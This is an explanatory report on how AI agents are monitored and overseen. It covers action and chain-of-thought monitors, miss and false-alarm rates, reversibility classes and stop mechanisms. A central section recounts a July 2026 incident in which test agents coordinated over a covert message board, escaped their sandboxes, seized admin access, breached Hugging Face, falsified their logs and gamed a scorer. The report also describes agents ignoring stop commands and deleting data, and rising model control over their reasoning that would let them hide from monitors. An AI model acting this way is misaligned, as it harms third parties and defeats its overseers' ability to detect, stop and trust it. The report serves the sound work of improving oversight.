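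Auto-review, an optional reviewing agent in OpenAI's Codex, checks only the actions that would leave a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 (about 93%) stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

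In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of real ones. This difference doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because synthetic actions may be easier to catch. Auto mode also did much better on synthetic cases than on real ones, although the synthetic cases involved a different kind of harm.

### Apollo Research's test

Apollo Research spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. The actions covered general failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of cases the monitor had missed, with recommendations. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

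To check whether the changes worked on new cases, Apollo retested the monitor on a set Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of the actions in that set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Developers can easily make a monitor catch examples they have already studied, so the results on unseen cases suggest that the improvement was real. Apollo's own account gives no miss rates, so these figures come from Anthropic.

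The 12% and 7% figures come from cases Apollo designed to find the monitor's weaknesses, so they don't measure how often auto mode misses harmful actions in ordinary use. Anthropic describes these cases as more malicious than anything its agents would do unprompted, so real mistakes might be easier to catch. They could also be harder to catch. An earlier version missed 17% of real cases, which is a reason not to treat 7% as an upper limit.

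In a separate evaluation by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves.

### Reading the chain of thought

Similar actions can have different purposes. An agent that copies a customer database may be making a backup or preparing to send the data to someone who should not have it. A monitor that sees only the copying has little evidence of which it is, but the agent may state its purpose in its chain of thought before any data leaves the company. Reading the reasoning can also reveal failures that involve no suspicious action, such as an agent deliberately doing poorly on a test.

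A monitor that looks only at actions, by contrast, can catch a harmful command whatever the agent wrote beforehand. Anthropic therefore regards the two methods as complementary. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reads both the agent's actions and what it writes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company applies this monitor whenever outside customers' agents use tools, which takes significant computing power.

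Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, say that this kind of monitoring requires five conditions. The model must write out its reasoning and need to do so for complex work, people must be able to read the text, and the text must reflect what the model is really doing. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and it must do so better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. The first three conditions depend on the model, and recent evidence suggests that all three are at risk.

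Models can do some tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor no reasoning to read. OpenAI reports that the set of such tasks is "greatly expanded" for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers have also built experimental models that reason in internal numerical states instead of text. Davies and Bearman see a commercial incentive to develop such models, since writing out reasoning takes time and computing power.

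Whoever runs the monitor also needs access to the text. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic gave customers reasoning text, whereas OpenAI gave them only summaries. A company that builds an agent on OpenAI's models therefore cannot check the full reasoning with its own monitor and has to rely on OpenAI's. Developers have some good reasons to withhold the text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

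A model's reasoning may not be **legible** to people. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues observed advanced models drifting away from standard English and using words in unnatural ways. When OpenAI published reasoning from a more recent incident, it added plain-language translations. Davies and Bearman propose that developers rate legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Google DeepMind already reports a score of this kind. It says that its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning remains legible.

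A model's written reasoning is not always connected to what the model does. The model can settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. The written steps can also help the model compute without describing what it is computing. Anthropic's tests consistently find some reasoning that does not reflect the model's thinking, though they find less of it in the company's more powerful models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations.

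A related measure is how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Low control is reassuring, because it suggests that the model would struggle to disguise its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online analysis, quotes OpenAI's results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word:

| Model | Chains of thought the model successfully controlled |
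|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase is large, but *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that OpenAI's models started from a lower level than Anthropic's. Other developers report less change. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version, and only with the most effective instructions. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. A model that can control its reasoning may never use that ability to hide anything.

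OpenAI bases its concern largely on tests in which it told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection. It also says the model behaves better than its predecessor and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Fewer flags can mean either that a model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to see. When the model's reasoning has become less revealing, telling which is true requires evidence from its actions.

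If a developer penalises a model during training for writing about bad intentions in its chain of thought, the model may learn to stop writing about them while still acting on them. Developers who want to monitor the chain of thought therefore have to be careful about using it to correct the model.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that the monitor catches 89% of the harmful actions, the rate at which auto mode caught the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with human testers, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 89 harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones.

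The monitor catches 89 harmful actions and misses 11. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 5,000. Of 5,089 alerts, only 89 are real, which is 1.7%. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*. If one action in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, about 64% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. A monitor can therefore perform very well in a test where half of the actions are harmful and still overwhelm its users with false alarms in real use. With one harmful action in 10,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of the alerts to be real.

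A second check can help. Suppose another model looks again at each flagged action, clears 95% of the false alarms, and wrongly clears 11% of the real ones. Auto mode's second stage changed the results on Anthropic's real actions by about this much. Alternatively, two monitors could each examine every action, with an alert if either objects. If both had the original error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, the results would be:

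| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 89 | 11 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Second check of flagged actions | 79 | 21 | 250 | 24% |
| Two monitors, either can object | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

Checking only the flagged actions takes little computing, because the second model runs about 5,000 times instead of a million. The main drawback is that ten extra harmful actions get through. Having two monitors examine every action catches nearly all the harmful ones but doubles the computing and the false alarms.

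The better arrangement depends on what happens after an alert. If a block just makes the agent try another approach, 5,000 false alarms in a million actions may be tolerable. If each alert goes to a person, reviewing all 5,089 at 20 seconds each would take about 28 hours, and only one in 57 would be real. That is close to the repetitive work that people do badly. The second check leaves only 329 alerts, about one in four of them real, so a reviewer could spend five minutes on each in roughly the same total time.

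An organisation can also combine these approaches by blocking the most dangerous actions on the slightest suspicion and blocking the rest only on stronger evidence. For a command that deletes a live database, a few hundred false alarms are probably worth accepting to avoid one miss.

### Who checks the monitor

Kolt's worry that an AI monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it checks applies directly to auto mode, which uses a Claude model to check a Claude agent. In some sessions both run on the same model, as when a user chooses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the agent. If the agent wrongly treats a deletion as harmless, the monitor may well make the same mistake.

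Anthropic's results show that the overlap is far from complete. Claude had attempted all 52 overeager actions, and a monitor that was also Claude stopped 83% of them. This is probably partly because the monitor has a different job. Trębacz and colleagues explain in a 2026 post that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Auto mode's monitor also doesn't see the agent's justification.

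Still, the misses suggest that the monitor and the agent share some faults. The monitor most often failed by reading too much permission into a vague request, which also makes agents overeager. Separating the two roles offers even less protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a defence against this, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless. Davies and Bearman add that a monitor must not collude with the model it watches.

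Using a model from another developer should reduce the overlap, since its training will have differed, but the evaluations above do not measure by how much. The organisation may also have to send private transcripts to a second company, and the independent model may be less capable. In OpenAI's tests, more capable models were better at recognising risks and at working out what the user wanted. A weak independent monitor could easily miss more than a strong one that shares some of the agent's faults.

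Another reply is to use several layers of safeguards. An organisation can run the agent in a sandbox, forbid some actions, monitor the remaining actions and the agent's reasoning, and have software review the finished work. Sandboxes and fixed rules are especially useful here because they do not depend on a model's judgement.

An extra layer, like a human backup, helps only if it catches what the others miss. In the illustration, two monitors caught 99 of the 100 harmful actions because their mistakes were unrelated. If the second monitor had caught only two of the 11 that the first missed, the two together would have caught 91, and the organisation would have paid for a million extra checks to stop two more harmful actions.

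People can review the alerts, as they do at OpenAI. Reviewers apply a different kind of judgement and can correct many false alarms. However, they can't catch harmful actions that the monitor misses, because they see only what it flags. If the agent and the monitor share a fault, the reviewers may see nothing wrong.

Finding what a monitor misses requires testing it on actions already known to be harmful, as Apollo Research did. An organisation can plant such actions in its own records, much as it can plant errors to test human reviewers. It can also check after every harmful incident whether the monitor examined the action and why the monitor let it through. Organisations need to repeat the tests because developers update monitors and agents at different times. Apollo plans to run new tests when a monitor changes or when more capable agents raise the risk.

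Outsiders need access to test monitors well. Some developers shared full chains of thought with the evaluator METR in a 2026 pilot, but Davies and Bearman found that the main published results still came from developers' own tests, which differ too much to compare. Davies and Bearman ask developers to report what share of harmful actions their monitors miss and how the monitor they tested differs from the one in use. They don't ask developers to report whether the monitor receives all the relevant activity.

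## Coverage: what monitoring missed in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor examines. A monitor that catches 89% of the harmful actions it examines will catch none in a run it isn't connected to.

The share of all harmful actions that a monitor catches is its detection rate multiplied by the share of harmful actions it examines. If a company monitors 95% of what its agents do, but half of the harmful actions fall in the other 5%, perhaps because the company has turned off other safeguards there, a monitor with an 89% detection rate would catch 0.5 × 0.89, or about 45%, of the harmful actions. Improving the detection rate to 99% would raise this only to about 50%, while extending the original monitor to the last 5% of activity would raise it to 89%.

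According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 during a set of cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI was not monitoring their chain of thought. The company was already doing this monitoring in most of its internal use of coding agents and in many training runs.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI was using it to measure the hacking ability of its models, including an internal research model it did not plan to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal service, and some found they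 could leave notes for each other there.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes in the shared service during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
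| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | A security alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Built a new message board, got back online and found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the web | OpenAI did not detect this |
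| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and ran commands on 41 of its servers | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Turned to OpenAI's own systems and took control of a research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and announced this publicly |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Agents shared credentials, assigned each other work and sometimes handed over their notes before their runs ended.

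Most were looking for information about the program that would score them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, so they searched Hugging Face to find out how it worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

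Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent even considered alerting a person, and none where an agent tried to. This is strong evidence that people cannot yet rely on agents to report harmful actions.

OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The company did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

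OpenAI did not either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The two companies made the connection three days later, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

### Monitoring that OpenAI left off

OpenAI ran these tests without several safeguards that it applies to the agents it offers customers, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and Auto-review, which checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and safeguards that kept blocking the models would have spoiled the measurement.

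That is a good reason to remove a monitor that blocks actions, but a poor reason to leave out one that only sends alerts, since it can read the agent's output without changing what the agent can do. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in tests like these, so it evidently considers monitoring compatible with them.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token".

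But the claim concerns the system in use after the incident, not the one that existed in July. OpenAI also says it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at recognising this type of behaviour in its retrospective reviews. Success on this incident is therefore weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, so it is hard to judge whether the page would have stood out among others that day.

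The outside investigators did not examine the claim. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, and they did not see the company's report before publication.

Other missing safeguards may have been more valuable than monitoring. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99%. Coverage therefore matters for every safeguard, including an agent's instructions.

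### Warnings that people did not act on

People at OpenAI had already seen signs of the problem, so wider coverage would not have fixed everything. A team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, responders investigating a security alert found agents in an ExploitGym run using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

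After the shared service failed in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Responders blocked the weakness they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. OpenAI says the leaders handling the failure did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered, although its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

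The delay may also have affected the research model that drove the attack, which was in training while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for getting around their restrictions, and that such behaviour became more common during one training run. A prompt response in May might therefore have prevented some of this behaviour as well as stopped individual runs.

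Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the September New York Times report that describes these emails. According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols in response.

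The newspaper saw the emails, but the employees spoke anonymously, and the published opening does not show whether they had ExploitGym in mind. If the account is right, executives had a chance to close the gap but chose to keep to the schedule, and a better monitor would not have changed that decision.

Relations between OpenAI and some of its safety staff have since worsened. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company fired people involved in investigating the attack. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI replied with a memo and a public statement. Whichever side is right, a company that relies on its staff to report problems needs them to believe they can do so safely.

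### Harm spread across several runs

Many monitors examine one action or one run at a time. OpenAI has written that checking individual actions is no longer enough to track what a model is trying to do over hours, days or weeks. The July incident suggests that checking a whole run can also be insufficient. One agent found credentials on the public internet and posted them to the message board, and others used them in the attack, so an investigator would need several transcripts to see how the break-in happened.

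The agents also coordinated across runs. Wijk and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task because the results would help the others. A reviewer who read only one such transcript could think the agent had just done its work badly.

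A monitor could look for coordination by comparing runs, for example by checking whether supposedly separate agents were writing to the same place or using the same credential. It would need a list of which agents were allowed to communicate, since OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to one another in some settings. Comparing every run with every other would take a lot of computation when tens of thousands are under way, so the monitor would probably have to focus on the systems that the runs share.

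This weakness probably mattered less in July than the others. Many agents wrote openly about a "swarm" or "collective", so a monitor reading just one of their transcripts would have found plenty to report. The weakness would matter much more if each agent knew only its own small part of a plan.

### What outside investigators could learn in six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI brought them to its offices three times between late July and mid-August, for six days in total. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

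Their work shows how much effort it takes to review agents after the fact, even with the company's cooperation. Three people could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long. So they had AI agents search the transcripts and summarise what they found, and checked selected passages themselves. The analysis cost $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. At the same rate, reviewing 20,000 runs would cost about $6 million.

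The AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

The investigators also had incomplete coverage. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, and coverage rose to a little over 90%. The additional transcripts changed their account substantially.

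On the third visit, they learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained an entry that did not match what had happened, such as invented output for a command. An earlier search for deception had missed this. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests by agents trying to fool the automated scorer, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

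Agents also tried to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, apparently without success. They could edit some log files in their sandboxes, but OpenAI kept the transcripts in a different way.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems inconsistent with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors read different logs. This matters because a monitor that reads false records can miss an attack even with complete coverage.

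OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It did not cover the agents' behaviour in training since May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

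### What OpenAI has changed

By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. This rule would have covered the July agents, but less capable models can still run without such monitoring.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff would now need a reason to continue a run like the one in June, which they let continue because they saw no need to stop it. This may be the most important change, because it addresses warnings that people saw and set aside. But it will be disruptive if false alarms are common, and staff under pressure to finish a test may be tempted to dismiss alerts too readily.

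Thirty minutes is quick for a person, but these agents can act faster. On 11 July, credentials from Hugging Face's servers were on the message board 26 minutes after the first leak. The rule would have helped only if the alert had come before the break-in, and OpenAI says it would have. OpenAI is working on ways to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

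Stopping one run may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI is developing tools to halt whole groups of related tests and plans to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate. It is also drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

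Other changes are meant to reduce OpenAI's reliance on monitoring. The company removed the shared service from the research environment and is placing two independent layers of network restrictions around risky code. It is also training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task turns out to be impossible.

### A lapse, or agents outrunning oversight

The incident can be seen as a lapse because OpenAI already had suitable monitors but had not turned them on for these tests. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he was not sure why leading AI companies don't analyse their agents' logs, which "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" (Fortune, 2026).

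Others see the incident as a sign that oversight cannot keep up. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that organisations no longer have time to detect and respond to an attack before the damage is done. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them, and rebuilt their message board within about three days of OpenAI erasing it. They also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for part of its security monitoring tool. The tool had already raised the alarm that day, but agents with such access might be able to disable a monitor before it raises one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

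The first reading fits the evidence from July better. No chain-of-thought monitoring was running, so the agents did not have to evade it, and they left signs that people noticed weeks in advance. Wider coverage would have produced another alert, but that might not have been enough, because OpenAI had already received one and let the test continue.

The second reading may describe the next few years better. Monitoring would have been relatively easy in July because the agents wrote plainly about what they were doing and were mostly trying to fool a scorer rather than people. A model with as much control over its chain of thought as GPT-6 Astra has might hide an attack even from a monitor that covered everything it did.

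Neither reading is a good argument for close supervision. Tens of thousands of agents were running, some for days, so nobody could have approved each action. Approval prompts would also have protected only the routes where OpenAI had placed them, and these agents found routes OpenAI did not know existed.

Cotra draws a different lesson in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), calling for common rules enforced "uniformly and fairly". If OpenAI's executives did refuse to slow down testing because they wanted to release models on time, common rules are a reasonable response, since a company is more likely to delay a release to close a gap in its monitoring if its competitors have to do the same.

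## Supervision matched to risk: which actions need a person's decision

In July 2026, nobody could have approved every action OpenAI's agents took, but people did decide whether to restart the tests. In a middle position between close supervision and leaving agents alone, people make a few chosen decisions like this one, with enough time and information to judge, and software monitors the rest. This approach depends on people making those decisions well.

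### Graduated autonomy

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under Principle 10, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because they cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. Live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted checks can cover the other actions.

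Deployers can use graduated autonomy, relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". An agent that handles customers' emails might begin by drafting replies for a person to send, then send routine replies itself, and later issue small refunds.

The principle does not specify how much evidence is enough. Even reviewers who never make mistakes need to see about 30,000 harmless actions to show that no more than one in 10,000 is harmful. An agent that takes 300 actions a day needs 100 days to produce that many, and its developer may well replace the underlying model before then. A good record can show that an agent rarely makes common mistakes, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. To judge the risk of those, a deployer has to consider what an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

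### What counts as reversible

Exact restoration has three requirements, according to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?* There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever took the action must be able to put that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Many actions fail at least one of these tests but are still partly repairable, so the researchers use five classes:

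| Class | What recovery takes | Who decides by default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, as when an agent reads a file | The agent |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | The agent, which then notifies the user |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost, such as a cancellation fee | A person, or the agent within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | A person, each time |
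| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | A person, each time |

The line between the last two classes depends partly on cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which has its own classification, also calls an action irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much.

A sent email is irreversible under the five-class scheme, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may have read it. A correction can repair some of the damage, but it is better for the mail program to hold each message for half a minute before sending it, while it is still easy to cancel.

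A backup makes a deletion easy to reverse only if the backup survives the deletion and the owner can use it. PocketOS's own backups disappeared along with its database. Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite, as Abdelwahab explains, and it recovered the data, but Crane could not have done so himself, so the deletion was hard for him to reverse. Recovering the data also did not undo the 30-hour outage reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

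Restoring a file can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague changes a file after an agent has edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A program that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged, and a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

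The remedy for publishing a secret depends on what the secret is. If an agent posts a password on a public website, deleting the post does not remove the copies, but the owner can make them useless by changing the password before anyone uses it. Publishing medical records has no comparable remedy, because nobody can change a patient's diagnosis.

Whether an action needs a person's decision should depend on its severity as well as its reversibility. If every irreversible action needed approval, people might have to review thousands of harmless emails a day from one customer service agent. Anthropic combined severity and reversibility in the scale it used to grade harm in Claude Code sessions. On that scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

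### Small steps that do harm together

Judging actions one at a time fails when the harm comes from their number or sequence. On 1 August 2012, a coding defect at the trading firm Knight Capital caused its software to send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The firm lost more than $460 million. The loss averaged about $115 an order, and few rules that judge each order separately would require a person's decision for an amount that small. Knight's software was not an AI agent, but an agent with a trading account could make the same mistake.

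A rule for such cases has to track the total loss across actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that looks for a way to reverse a whole sequence of actions and adds up what would be lost in doing so. It also has a hard gate, so that an irreversible step is not missed in a long series of steps that can be reversed with little loss.

The order of an agent's actions matters most for data leaks. Reading a confidential file and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but an agent that reads the file first could put its contents into the web address it requests. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any action in the same session that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

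In recorded runs that included 29 attacks with an identifiable harmful action, this rule would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before every change. This rule added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. However, the advantage came entirely from treating web pages as a possible leak, and the test did not measure whether a person would have refused approval.

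However, the rule required approval for 1,904 of the 8,761 actions in harmless runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible implied about two reviewers for an organisation whose agents take 300,000 actions a day. If one in five actions needed approval, the same organisation would need about 45. The two rates come from different kinds of work, and the rule also sends some reversible actions to a person, but the gap shows how much the workload depends on which actions the organisation chooses to review.

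### What stop buttons and rollbacks need

Deployers can allow more actions without a person's approval if they can halt the agent and repair the damage. A stop button works only if people have chosen in advance what will trigger it, there is enough time for it to take effect, and stopping leaves things in a safe state.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the right triggers for an agent in unfamiliar situations. This is a serious problem for triggers based on particular events, but less so for limits on totals, such as money spent or records deleted, which can be set without foreseeing why an agent might go wrong. At Anthropic, Claude Code once tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated monitor caught it, but a cap on how many things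 an agent may shut down at once could have done so too. A cap would not have saved PocketOS, because it lost everything to a single command.

The trigger also has to stop the action or alert a person. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight had preset capital limits and a risk-monitoring tool, but the tool was not linked to the system that sent orders, so passing the limits did not stop the orders. Emails sent before the market opened would have revealed the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody reviewed them in time. The orders kept going out while staff looked for the cause.

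An agent may not stop when told to, as Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, found in February 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and her messages. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. Over three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the agent carried on. She ran to the agent's computer and, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports, stopped it by killing all the processes there.

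The model has to interpret any message sent to an agent, and it can misread the message or act before taking it into account. The Singapore report therefore recommends that developers put the means of stopping an agent outside its reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with it. A legal requirement for a stop button, such as the EU's for high-risk systems, will achieve little if the button only sends the agent a message.

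Yue had minutes to intervene, while Crane had nine seconds. When an action is too fast for anyone to interrupt, the system that carries it out can delay it, as Railway now does with deletions. Railway's dashboard also collects proposed changes so that a user can inspect them together before any takes effect. Delays work well for deletions because hardly anyone needs data gone within the hour, but they work much less well for trades and emergency repairs.

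Stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave things worse. An agent moving customer records between two databases, for example, may have removed some from the first without yet writing them to the second. One remedy is to group related actions so that software can reverse them as a unit. The software has to reverse the actions' effects in the world, because resetting the agent's conversation changes only what the agent remembers. *Revisable by Design* separates the two because a conversation can always return to an earlier point, while effects in the world often can't be reversed.

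Even a successful rollback needs a check for later changes. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a table that an agent had created returned a database to its original state, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added to the table. When a check for later changes ran first, it held back the deletion and saved the row.

### When a human review is worth its cost

For an action that nobody can stop or undo, the remaining protection is a decision beforehand. Whether that decision is worth a person's time depends on the cost of the review, the chance that the action is harmful, and the share of harmful actions that the person would stop. Review pays for itself when the harm exceeds

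cost of one review ÷ (chance of harm × share of harmful actions the person stops).

A 20-second review by someone paid $60 an hour costs $0.33. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would be worth paying when a harmful action would do more than about $3,300 of damage. With the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's experiment, that threshold rises to about $24,500.

If an automated monitor also checks the actions, the person's review is worth only what it adds to the monitor. In the experiment, that was 6 dangerous commands out of 1,053 (0.57%), which raises the threshold to $585,000. But if the organisation asks a person only about a group of actions in which one in 100 is harmful, the threshold falls by a factor of 100.

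| What the person reviews | Chance of harm | Harmful actions only the person stops | Review pays if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, with no monitor | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $24,500 |
| Every action, with a monitor | 1 in 10,000 | 0.57% | $585,000 |
| Selected actions, with no monitor | 1 in 100 | 13.6% | $245 |
| Selected actions, with a monitor | 1 in 100 | 0.57% | $5,850 |

Losing a live database could easily cost a small company more than $5,850, while few of the actions a coding agent takes in an afternoon could cost anyone $585,000. Given these numbers, it makes sense to ask a person about a suspicious deletion, but not about every command.

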